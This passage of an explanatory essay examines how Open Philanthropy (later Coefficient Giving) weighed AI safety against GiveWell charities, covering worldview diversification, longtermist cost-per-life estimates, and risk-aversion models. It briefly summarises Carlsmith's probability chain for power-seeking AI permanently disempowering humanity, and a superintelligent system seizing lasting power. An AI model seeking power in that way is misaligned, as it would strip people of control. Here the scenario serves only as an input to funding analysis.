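Karnofsky's 10% was a judgement he formed in conversation with advisers, and he said he could not share all the reasons for it publicly. Open Philanthropy later had its staff write long reports on the assumptions behind the programme, and called this work worldview investigations.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated when transformative AI would arrive from the amount of computation needed to train a system about as capable as a human brain. The estimates of that amount included a low one of about 10²⁴ operations, based on all the computation a brain does as a person grows up, and a high one of about 10⁴¹, based on the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected when someone could afford that much computation as chips and algorithms improved and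 budgets grew. The median date was around 2050, which Cotra revised to around 2040 in 2022.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, which Open Philanthropy lists among its staff's key writings on AI, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The report is a clear example of sequence thinking, because each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

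| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, with severe effects | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
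| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six together** | **about 5%** |

Laying out the steps lets a critic say exactly which one is wrong, but the product is still very sensitive to small changes. It would fall to 1.6% if every figure were ten percentage points lower, and rise to almost 13% if every figure were ten points higher, with the last at 100%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Both authors had thus become more worried within two years. Open Philanthropy had already decided to prioritise AI in 2016, so neither report could have led to that decision.

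Open Philanthropy's new priority did not replace giving to GiveWell's charities. In 2015 Good Ventures supplied about 60% of the $120 million that GiveWell directed, or roughly $72 million. The grants to OpenAI and MIRI totaled $36.9 million over several years, although Open Philanthropy made other AI grants too. Its giving through GiveWell had grown to about $350 million by 2022, after its share of GiveWell's total dipped in the years between. Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could place, so it did not have to cut funding for bed nets to fund AI. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, from December 2016, Karnofsky (2016) was still discussing where to set the bar for a grant. The published cases for the OpenAI and MIRI grants included no cost per life saved that could be compared with that bar.

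## Dividing one fortune among worldviews

Open Philanthropy decided it could fund both bed nets and AI safety without settling which did more good. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview favours charities with strong evidence that serve the world's poorest people, another favours farm animals, and another favours preventing global catastrophes. People who hold different worldviews disagree about facts, about morality, and about method, such as how far to trust a rough estimate. Worldview diversification means giving substantial money to the causes favoured by each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal amounts.

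### One best guess or several

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated at the time that bed nets prevented the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies stop using caged hens spared 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as nets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if hens don't matter at all. Very few weights in between make the two roughly equal. With perfect information, one worldview would probably be far better than the others. Even a 1% chance of a 10,000-fold advantage is a 100-fold advantage in expectation, which suggests putting everything behind the best guess.

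Investors spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them more than doubling it would help. Karnofsky thought this didn't apply to a foundation, which suffers no special disaster if its grants fail. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral, caring only about the expected amount of good. A risk-averse donor has a further reason to diversify, but Karnofsky's case for diversifying did not depend on risk aversion.

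It depended instead on deep uncertainty and diminishing returns. He thought that with more reflection any of several worldviews might look best, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it. He also guessed that in causes such as AI safety, where tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Cash transfers were an exception, since the next poor family gains about as much as the last. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the money does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Splitting the money equally among all ten does 14 units of good, compared with 10 if it all goes to the best one.

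Karnofsky then supposed that the estimates were badly wrong, so that one unknown worldview was worth 1,000 units and another nothing. Funding all ten would then produce about 1,008 units, while funding only the apparent best would produce about 208 in expectation. With errors this large, an apparent lead hardly matters, because any of the ten could be the one worth 1,000.

The hen example is hard to reconcile with these calculations. Karnofsky acknowledged that if one worldview's opportunities were better by orders of magnitude, this would probably outweigh diminishing returns. He tended to think that the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable, all things considered, but this was a judgement in the style of cluster thinking, not a calculation.

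Karnofsky also listed practical gains. Staff with experience in several causes can expand quickly in one of them if the funder changes its mind. A funder with several causes can advise more donors, use lessons from one field in another, and show the press that it isn't attached to a single odd idea. It can also learn more about its own judgement. If ten causes each have a one-in-five chance of a large success, the chance of at least one success is 89%, so ten failures would suggest that something was wrong, whereas failure in a single such cause would be expected. He noted that ten is still a small number of bets, all chosen by similar reasoning. Most of these gains require a large staff and budget, and he did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

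### Splitting $100 million

An invented example with two causes makes the effect of diminishing returns easier to see. A funder has $100 million to divide between health and AI safety, and Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does twice the good holds for both. The good done by spending a share s of the money on either cause is then proportional to s^0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. Spending everything on health does 1 unit of good, and spending everything on AI safety does r units.

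The best split makes the last dollar equally valuable in both causes. Setting the two slopes equal gives

r × s^(−0.7) = (1 − s)^(−0.7)

where s is AI's share. It follows that AI should get r^1.43 times as much money as health.

| AI's advantage (r) | Best split, AI / health | Best split compared with all to AI | Even split compared with all to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50m / $50m | 62% more good | 62% more good |
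| 2 | $73m / $27m | 25% more | 22% more |
| 5 | $91m / $9m | 7% more | 3% less |
| 10 | $96m / $4m | 3% more | 11% less |
| 100 | $99.9m / $0.1m | 0.1% more | 18% less |

An even split beats putting everything into one cause as long as AI is less than about 4.3 times as good. The best split always leaves something for health, but partly because the curve makes the first few dollars for any cause extremely valuable. Karnofsky meant his guess to apply only around the amounts Open Philanthropy might actually spend. If health behaves more like cash transfers, with every dollar doing as much good as the one before, a risk-neutral funder should give AI $18 million when r is 1, $48 million when r is 2, and everything once r reaches 3.3.

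Expected value therefore supports a substantial split only when the causes are fairly close. For larger gaps, Karnofsky had a different argument, based on what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would be rich. Suppose one person cares only about AI and another only about health, and a coin toss will give one of them the $100 million. Without a deal, each has an even chance that the whole sum goes to their own cause, so each expects half the good it could do there. If they promise to share the money equally, each is certain of 81% of that good, because half the money does 81% as much as all of it. Both should accept the deal whatever the value of r, since neither has to compare AI with health.

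After the toss, the winner has reason to regret the promise. If AI is 100 times as good as health on some common scale, keeping the promise does 18% less good than breaking it. In that case only the fairness rule justifies the even split. The rule depends on diminishing returns, because if half the money did exactly half the good, two risk-neutral people would gain nothing by sharing. It also depends on their having no common scale. If both cared about the total and knew AI was 100 times as good, they would agree in advance to give AI nearly everything.

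### The 2018 plan

In 2018 Open Philanthropy published a tentative plan for turning the policy into budgets. The plan covered three main worldviews. Under the long-termist one, a grant's value depended on how much it improved the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. The other two were near-termist and differed in whether animals mattered as well as people. Measuring every grant on a single scale would probably have given all the money to one worldview, so Open Philanthropy expected to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants.

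One of the plan's reasons for distrusting a single scale is mathematical. Suppose a funder thinks a person is equally likely to matter as much as 100 chickens or as much as a million. If a person counts as 1, a chicken is worth either 1/100 or 1/1,000,000. The average is about 1/200, so a person is worth about 200 chickens. If a chicken counts as 1 instead, a person is worth either 100 or 1,000,000, and the average is 500,050 chickens. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the choice of unit, and nothing in those beliefs determines which unit is right.

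Open Philanthropy also thought a single scale would miss some opportunities that most people would want to take. In its hypothetical example, a treatment for a rare disease would improve two million years of human life for $1 million and be 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Campaigns for hens would still do more than twice as much good per dollar on the single scale, so the treatment would get nothing.

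To set the size of each bucket, staff would first consider how likely they were to endorse each worldview after long reflection. A worldview with more at stake would get a larger share, but not as large as expected value alone would imply. Staff would also consider deals that the worldviews might have struck if they had been separate people. For example, the long-termist bucket might get more than its original share if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be above one level, and less if it was below another. Interested staff would each write down their preferred shares and discuss their differences. Tuna and Moskovitz would then make the final decision.

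| Purpose | Expected allocation |
|---|---|
| Long-termist work, such as AI safety and preventing pandemics | At least 50% of all capital |
| Straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% of all capital |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year |
| Farm animal welfare | Substantial, but undecided |

These categories could overlap, since vaccine research might also help prevent a catastrophic pandemic. AI safety had no guaranteed share of its own and would have to compete with other long-termist work.

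Karnofsky gave long-termism the largest share although his instincts leaned against the ethics behind it. He thought there was easily a 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as much as a count of the lives saved today would suggest. If all giving were compared on a single scale, that chance would multiply the expected value of preventing extinction by at least a hundred billion, which would leave nothing for bed nets.

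Straightforward charity meant helping people on the basis of fairly simple reasoning, without exotic claims or a high risk of self-deception. The 10% was a minimum, which Open Philanthropy would top up if the other buckets did not reach it. GiveWell's charities could get their 10% without anyone having to show that nets did as much good as AI safety. Karnofsky thought that less than 1% would clearly be too little, and that more than 50% would be too much if other opportunities seemed far better. He admitted that he could not fully explain why the allocation mattered, but one reason was that he trusted people more when they made a real sacrifice to help others in ways that anyone could recognise. He suspected that a version of himself who had never studied AI would distrust a funder that gave nothing of this kind. Others on Open Philanthropy's board did not share that reasoning but worried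 that a funder with only ambitious causes might deceive itself. Berger and Otis Reid of Coefficient Giving still disagreed in 2026 over giving to GiveWell as a form of diversification.

Open Philanthropy set aside half of this money as 5% of each year's giving. GiveWell could choose when to spend the other half, and it chose a pace close to the fastest available, which would have used up the money in about five years. Open Philanthropy then subtracted other grants connected with GiveWell, checked that the change from the previous year was not too large, and rounded the result. This gave $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017, a figure that was not based on how much those charities needed.

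The plan also ended the attempt to hold every grant to one benchmark. In 2016, staff had roughly compared possible grants with cash transfers where they could. Under the plan, a long-termist grant had to be better than the last grant the long-termist bucket would otherwise fund, but it did not have to beat bed nets.

However, a team did not necessarily spend the capital set aside for it. In 2021 Alexander Berger, the co-chief executive in charge of health and animal welfare, said that the long-termist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money. This underspending supports Karnofsky's view that returns diminish quickly in such causes. It also meant that AI safety was still not competing with bed nets for money.

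### Prices that change from year to year

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, criticised the practice of giving each cause a fixed sum every year. The quality of opportunities varies, so a fixed budget pays for weak grants in one cause while good ones go unfunded in another. In an invented example, the last $10 million in each budget achieves the following, and another $10 million would achieve about the same:

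| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Saves 1,000 lives | Saves 3,000 lives |
| AI safety | Lowers the risk of catastrophe by 8 in a million | Lowers the risk by 2 in a million |

A funder who leaves the $10 million with health in the first year, saving 1,000 lives rather than lowering the risk by 8 in a million, is acting as if each one-in-a-million reduction is worth less than 125 lives. By leaving $10 million with AI in the second year, the funder is acting as if the same reduction is worth more than 1,500 lives. No consistent set of values fits both choices. Moving $10 million from health to AI in the first year and the same amount back in the second would save 2,000 more lives and lower the risk by a further 6 in a million, at no extra cost.

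The funder gets more of both things, so it doesn't need a common scale to see this. Doubts about whether lives today can be compared with the long-run future therefore don't justify fixed yearly budgets.

Sempere considered letting the worldviews trade but disliked the result, because the agreed price would depend on irrelevant things such as who bargained harder. Sempere thought it better to estimate the relative value of outcomes in different causes, then allocate money so that the last dollar spent had the same value in every cause and year. Sempere conceded that such estimates were very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, but thought that improving them would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

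On the Effective Altruism Forum, where *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* also appeared, one commenter replied that the same waste occurs under a single worldview if its budget is fixed each year. Each bucket could avoid this by saving and borrowing. In the example, health would save $10 million from its first year for its second, and AI would borrow $10 million from its second year for its first, with the same result as the trade. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan allowed for saving, and GiveWell's flexible half was an example. But Open Philanthropy also wanted stable budgets for each cause, so that specialists could plan better and would not have to compare every grant with those in other fields. Stable budgets bring back some of the waste that Sempere described, but they require less work.

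Borrowing poses a particular problem with AI, because if people who worry about it become more alarmed every year, their bucket could keep borrowing from the one for farm animals and promise to repay the money when the danger falls. Open Philanthropy's own forecasters show how this could happen, since Cotra and Carlsmith both became more worried within two years of their reports. If the alarm is mistaken, the money may never be repaid, and separate buckets are partly meant to protect other causes from such a mistake. The commenter suggested that the AI side could state in advance what would make it more or less alarmed, although this would take a lot of new work. According to another comment, if the alarm is justified, a funder that refuses to lend gives up more and more protection from AI for each animal it helps.

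The flaw Sempere identified is also worse when funders define buckets by cause instead of by values. One commenter imagined that every animal except a single koala had died, so the entire animal budget would go to the koala. Another answered that someone who cares about animals also cares about people, and would move the money to them. Similarly, a funder with a bucket reserved for AI safety would have to keep spending it there after the good opportunities ran out, but could switch a long-termist bucket to pandemics.

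### Who gets a share

If a funder divides its money equally among worldviews, the size of each share depends on how it counts them. Open Philanthropy's two questions, whether to focus on the long term and whether to count animals, produce four combinations. Two of these are long-termist, so equal shares would give long-termism half the money. But Karnofsky thought the two long-termist versions led to nearly the same grants and could be treated as one, which would reduce long-termism's share to a third. Setting shares by how plausible each worldview is avoids this problem in principle, since dividing a worldview in two also divides its probability. In practice, people may not adjust their probabilities this way. The philosopher Harry Lloyd notes in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a 2022 working paper, that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put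 four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks.

Lloyd nevertheless defends proportional shares for moral questions. In Lloyd's example, a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings is 60% confident in a moral theory that favours global health and 40% confident in one that favours future generations. Under each theory, a dollar does five times as much good for the favoured cause as for the other. The expected value of a dollar is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for health and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 for future generations. If she maximises expected value, she gives all her donations to health, but if her confidence in the first theory fell to 49%, she would give them all to future generations. Lloyd proposes treating each theory as the owner of a share of the money equal to her confidence in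 it, so she would give 60% to health and 40% to future generations.

Berger defended Open Philanthropy's policy on similar grounds. The arguments for a cause can be compelling on their own terms, and anyone who accepts them fully may end up giving that cause everything. Multiplying probabilities by stakes does not moderate this, because it usually leads to spending either all of the money or none of it on chickens. Berger thought a funder should be able to act on such arguments in part without committing everything to them. This describes a common reluctance well, but leaves open how large the partial commitment should be. Berger has also argued that funders should need a strong case for adding another worldview, since each one makes it harder to optimise and takes staff time. Berger was less concerned than philosophers about consistency and mainly wanted to know how a criticism would change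 the grants.

Proportional shares can waste money if the recipients work against each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is very good and another on which creating anyone is wrong. She gives half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and their effects cancel out. Bed nets do some good according to both theories, so giving everything to nets would be better than the split on either one.

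Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore model the decision as a bargain between theories, starting from what could be achieved under each with its own share. They choose the option with the highest product of the two sides' gains over that starting point. Gains of 4 and 4 beat gains of 2 and 6, because 16 is more than 12. If one side multiplies all its numbers by a trillion, every product becomes a trillion times larger and the choice stays the same, so long-termists could not win a larger share merely by pointing to the size of the future. A critic can object that this method ignores how much is at stake, even when the stakes really are that large.

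Health and AI safety do not cancel out this way, but bargaining could still help. Suppose each side has $50 million and thinks preventing pandemics does 60% as much good per dollar as its favourite cause. If both give all their money to pandemic work, each gets the equivalent of $60 million for its own cause instead of $50 million, as long as returns do not diminish.

The outcome also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In either year of Sempere's example, taken alone, one side would lose by giving up $10 million, so only a deal that covers both years benefits both sides. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that people bargain over whatever plans they can decide on at the time. For a foundation, this would presumably mean a multi-year budget.

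### The policy since 2025

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* restates the funder's policy under its new name. The funder now has four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. In 2018 it allocated money to science for practical reasons, but it now treats science as a worldview of its own.

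The main argument for dividing the money has also changed. In 2016 Karnofsky put expected value first and was unsure whether the worldviews could be compared at all. Coefficient Giving now thinks the strongest argument is that the worldviews may have no common scale, because they differ on what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It generally sets allocations by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard, and that many philosophers would dispute the premise. It still cites diminishing returns and the practical gains as reasons.

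The new argument fits the comparison between people and chickens better than the one between bed nets and AI safety. An AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today, and GiveWell counts lives too. A donor who ignores future generations can still compare the two by lives saved, and the remaining dispute is over how likely the catastrophe is and how much a grant reduces that likelihood. Open Philanthropy had noted in its 2018 plan that reducing catastrophic risks might be worth funding for the benefit of people alive today. Differences in values can explain why a funder doesn't base the decision on trillions of future people, but they are a weaker reason not to compare the two by present lives.

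Coefficient Giving does not claim a precise formula for balancing the worldviews, and the restatement sets no percentages like those of 2018. The policy is meant for dividing large sums across causes. Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors, or donors with firmer convictions, can reasonably choose a single area. It would consider concentrating its own money if it came to believe one worldview was overwhelmingly better than the rest.

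## Attempts to put bed nets and AI safety on one scale

A donor who cares only about the roughly eight billion people alive today can compare AI safety with bed nets by multiplying that number by the reduction in the chance of human extinction that the money buys. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by 0.001 points, each life costs $12,500.

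### People alive now

| Fall in the chance of extinction from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

If nets cost $5,000 per life saved, bed nets and AI safety work are equal at 0.0025 percentage points, or one chance in 40,000. Nobody has measured the figure in the first column, and the published values come from multiplying guesses together.

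The 0.001 figure comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). They started from two surveys, one of 352 AI researchers and one at a conference on global catastrophes. In both, the median estimate of the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%. To be conservative, Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut this risk by at least 1%, or 0.001 percentage points.

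Greaves and MacAskill use $4,000 per life for nets. On their figures, nets save about three times as many people alive today as AI safety does for the same money. If the surveys' 5% replaces the 0.1%, AI safety costs $250 per life and saves sixteen times as many people as nets. The surveys don't cover the other number, the 1%, which is a judgement about what money can achieve. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

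Older guesses are no more reliable. Beckstead suggested that a lifetime of effective donations might cut the risk by one in a billion. If those donations total $100,000, that is also 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion. Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar implies that $1 billion would save everyone on Earth, so it could only have applied to the first few dollars.

Two adjustments make AI safety compare less favorably. Extinction would kill mostly older children and adults, and GiveWell's 2024 weights assign 73 units to averting such a death and 116 to averting the death of a child under five. This raises the break-even point from 0.0025 to about 0.004 points. A catastrophe late in the century would also kill few of the people alive now.

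The amount already being spent matters more. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on AI safety, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. They called this neglect crucial to their argument. The same funder now expects to commit over $1 billion in a year. If, as Karnofsky guesses, ten times the money does about twice the good, a dollar added at $1 billion a year does about a twelfth as much good as one added at $30 million. More capable AI may have offset some of this decline by making the danger nearer and the research easier to test. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether the case for longtermism extends beyond the minimal form that the standard arguments establish.

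### Everyone who might live later

Counting future people changes the result far more than any of these adjustments. Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, meaning from about a century from now. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and ten billion people live in each century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the Solar System would allow about 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way about 10³⁶. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total, so that total depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously.

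Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one that rules out space settlement and conscious machines. They compare what $100 achieves, in lives or their equivalent:

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
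| Health systems that could stop a pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid figures rest on a NASA survey with a known cost and on estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The pandemic figures combine published estimates of the risk with World Bank costs and an assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%. For AI, both the size of the risk and the effect of the money are judgements. Even so, nets would do better than AI safety on this estimate only if the fall in risk were less than 1/4,000 of what Greaves and MacAskill assume.

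Adding up lives like this is also a moral choice. On some views, small benefits to a great many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to a few. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about one in 100,000, whereas unprotected young children in the areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo that GiveWell's grant covers have a nearly 1% chance of dying from malaria each year. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that such views conflict so deeply with strong longtermism that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to adjust their own position.

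### How long humanity would have to last

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the aim of adding up lives but disputes the totals. He argues that calculations like these often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, ignore other dangers, and assume too large a population. He thinks correcting these mistakes might reduce the estimated value of preventing extinction enough to threaten the case for prioritizing it.

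A short formula shows how the corrections work. Suppose v people live in each century and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one. Getting through this century then makes possible

v × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = v / r

lives, counting this century's. A grant that lowers this century's risk by d therefore saves d × v / r lives. The table applies the corrections one after another to the restricted estimate, with v at ten billion and d at the 0.001 points that Greaves and MacAskill assume for $1 billion. The 10% for other risks and the shrinking population are invented.

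| Assumption | Centuries' worth of lives protected | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years | 10,000 | 1 billion | $1 |
| The 0.1% risk from AI returns every century | 1,000 | 100 million | $10 |
| Other dangers add a risk of 10% per century | about 10 | 990,000 | about $1,000 |
| Population also halves every century | about 1.8 | 180,000 | about $5,500 |

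The first correction matters because a grant made today mainly lowers today's risk. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a million years, humanity needs an average risk below about 0.05% per century, roughly a hundredth of the risk the surveyed researchers estimated for AI alone. A donor who multiplies a small reduction in this century's risk by a million years of lives assumes that later generations will keep the risk that low.

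Under the formula, if AI were the only danger and a $1 billion grant always removed 1% of it, the grant would save 100 million lives whether the risk was 0.1% or 10% per century. When the risk is higher, the grant removes more risk, but the expected future it protects is shorter. A higher estimate of a risk that never goes away is therefore a reason to give more for the sake of people alive now, but not for the sake of future generations.

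Background risk lowers the estimate of future lives the most in this example. Even if AI safety work succeeded completely, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might end humanity a few centuries later. Population has less effect until it starts to shrink, which limits the total. If each century has half as many people as the one before, the whole future holds only about twice as many lives as this century, however safe it is.

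The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries after which the risk falls to almost nothing. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* defends giving this a real chance of being true, and even a small chance is enough to make the expected benefit large. If there is a 1% chance that after this century the risk drops to one in 10,000 per century while population holds steady, that possibility alone brings the expected benefit to ten million lives saved, at $100 each. Thorstad regards the drop in risk as an empirical claim that needs evidence, and assigning it a probability does not provide any. If donors have to make the probability very small, they face Pascal's mugging again.

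Advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. Greaves and MacAskill describe a world in which a superintelligent system, or a dictator who controls one, takes power and keeps it for as long as civilisation lasts. If the alternative is an equally stable good future, a grant that shifts the odds between the two has effects that last just as long. This answer holds only if AI also removes most other dangers. A good outcome this century that lasts only until the next disaster is worth no more than the value in the third row of the table.

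### Three ways to dislike risk

All these calculations use expected value, under which a one-in-100,000 chance of saving eight billion people counts the same as saving 80,000 for certain. Many donors would not treat the two alike. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on global health, animal welfare and AI, studied alternatives to expected value in its 2023 series *Causes and uncertainty*. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, part of the series, Laura Duffy examined several kinds of risk aversion: aversion to making no difference, to bad outcomes for the world, and to acting on unknown probabilities.

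Risk-weighted expected utility, one method that Rethink Priorities uses, can represent the first two. The donor multiplies a benefit by a number smaller than its probability p, such as p². With p², a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain, whereas a donor who follows expected value would need only a 1% chance. The following example applies this method to people alive now, assuming a 5% chance of extinction, nets that save a life for every $5,000 spent, and an AI programme that lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. Lives that nets save count only if humanity survives.

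| Attitude to risk | $1 billion for nets | $1 billion for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 190,000 lives | 80,000 lives |
| Dislikes bad outcomes for the world | 180,500 | 152,000 |
| Dislikes making no difference | 180,500 | 0.8 |

A donor who dislikes bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst possible states of the world. Extinction is the worst in this example, so the value of AI safety nearly doubles but remains below that of nets. The other donor considers only what the gift changes. The AI programme has a 99.999% chance of changing nothing, and this donor squares its small chance of success, so eight billion lives count for less than one. Including 10¹⁴ future people raises the total to only 10,000 lives. Raising the probability to the power of 1.1 instead of squaring it still cuts the programme's value for people alive now by about two-thirds.

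Disliking bad outcomes seems easier to defend as a way of helping others than disliking making no difference, since the people at risk have no stake in which donor saves them. For a donor who dislikes making no difference, the result also depends on whether funders are judged together or separately. If 1,000 funders each give $1 billion and each lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, together they lower it by one percentage point. Under the same rule, their work is worth 800,000 lives, or 800 per funder, if they are judged as a group, but 0.8 per funder if each is judged alone.

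Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, usually favours nets, but the result depends on which unknown the donor is pessimistic about. Suppose a donor thinks the AI programme might lower the risk of extinction by anything from 0.0001 to 0.01 percentage points and plans for the low end. AI safety then costs $125,000 per life. The chance of extinction without the programme is also unknown. If the donor instead makes the pessimistic assumption that this chance is 10%, and still assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of it, the cost falls to $125 per life.

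The philosopher Lara Buchak shows in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* that disliking risk can be a good reason to divide money among charities, and so can disliking unknown probabilities. A donor who doesn't know which of two programmes works can lower the chance of achieving nothing by splitting the money between them. Karnofsky's case for worldview diversification had not relied on this argument.

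Neither cause did best across the different attitudes to risk. Duffy found that campaigns to get hens out of cages were cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable kinds and levels of risk aversion in the study. Rethink Priorities found no decisive argument for any one decision theory, so it decided to keep calculating expected values and use other theories alongside them.

### From a calculator to a fund

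Rethink Priorities also built software, its 2023 cross-cause model, that lets people make the comparison themselves. The model used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. Rethink Priorities (2023) reported that the long-run value of reducing existential risk came mostly from extreme values of a few deeply uncertain inputs. The model simulated the benefits of reducing existential risk over the next 1,000 years, but for health it used a range of costs per year of healthy life that the user entered. Rethink Priorities called the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

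Two more tools followed. The Portfolio Builder divides a budget among causes according to the user's attitude to risk, and the Moral Parliament treats moral theories as delegates who have to agree on a budget. Both contributed to the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May 2026. The fund divides donations among eight other funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI safety and nuclear policy, and Sentinel Bio, which works on pandemics.

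The model behind the fund estimates each recipient's effects in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead. It multiplies each effect by a weight for its period and by a moral weight, then adds up the results. At launch it did this for 14 worldviews, each with its own weights and attitude to risk, and combined the results by nine methods. A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses a single worldview that ignores animals and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight. It scores the funds first by expected value and then with a sceptical rule, which reduces the weight of the best 2.5% of simulated results and ignores the best 0.1%.

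| Fund | Expected value | Best results discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, nuclear policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview, AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell All Grants Fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score falls by about 1%, while all three catastrophe funds go from enormously good to enormously harmful. The AI fund's negative score is about 25 times as large as its positive one. Its expected value is therefore a small positive difference between huge gains in a few simulations and huge losses in the rest. Changing the assumptions about how often AI grants backfire, or how much good the rare successes do, could easily make it negative.

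Valuing the far future did not help AI safety in this example either. Allocating by expected value sends all of the first $10 million to Sentinel Bio and splits $100 million 60 to 40 between Sentinel Bio and nuclear policy. AI safety gets nothing because its score is a tenth of theirs. This result depends on assumptions about how much of the total risk comes from each danger, and Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page expresses less confidence in the split among the catastrophe funds than in the rest of the allocation.

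A donor who is unsure which column to use must decide how to combine them. Suppose the donor is 80% confident in the sceptical rule. If the donor splits a $10 million budget in proportion to confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than 20,000. GiveWell has the highest average only if the donor's confidence in plain expected value is below about 4%. The AI fund's average is below zero unless that confidence is above about 96%.

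The actual fund relies on several other judgements that the example leaves out. Five of its 14 worldviews at launch, with 30% of the total weight, ignored everything more than 100 years away. The model also reduced the value of all the other funds by 40% to allow for what AI might do to their work. Rethink Priorities told a commenter that the 40% came from informal conversations with several people in the field. Raising it to 90% would not send much more money to AI safety, partly because the cut also applies to pandemic and nuclear work and a risk-averse worldview still counts against long shots. The model also assumes a time of perils, which Thorstad disputes. Staff called this assumption a weakness and said they had adopted it partly to keep the mathematics manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe it.

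### Effects that nobody can trace

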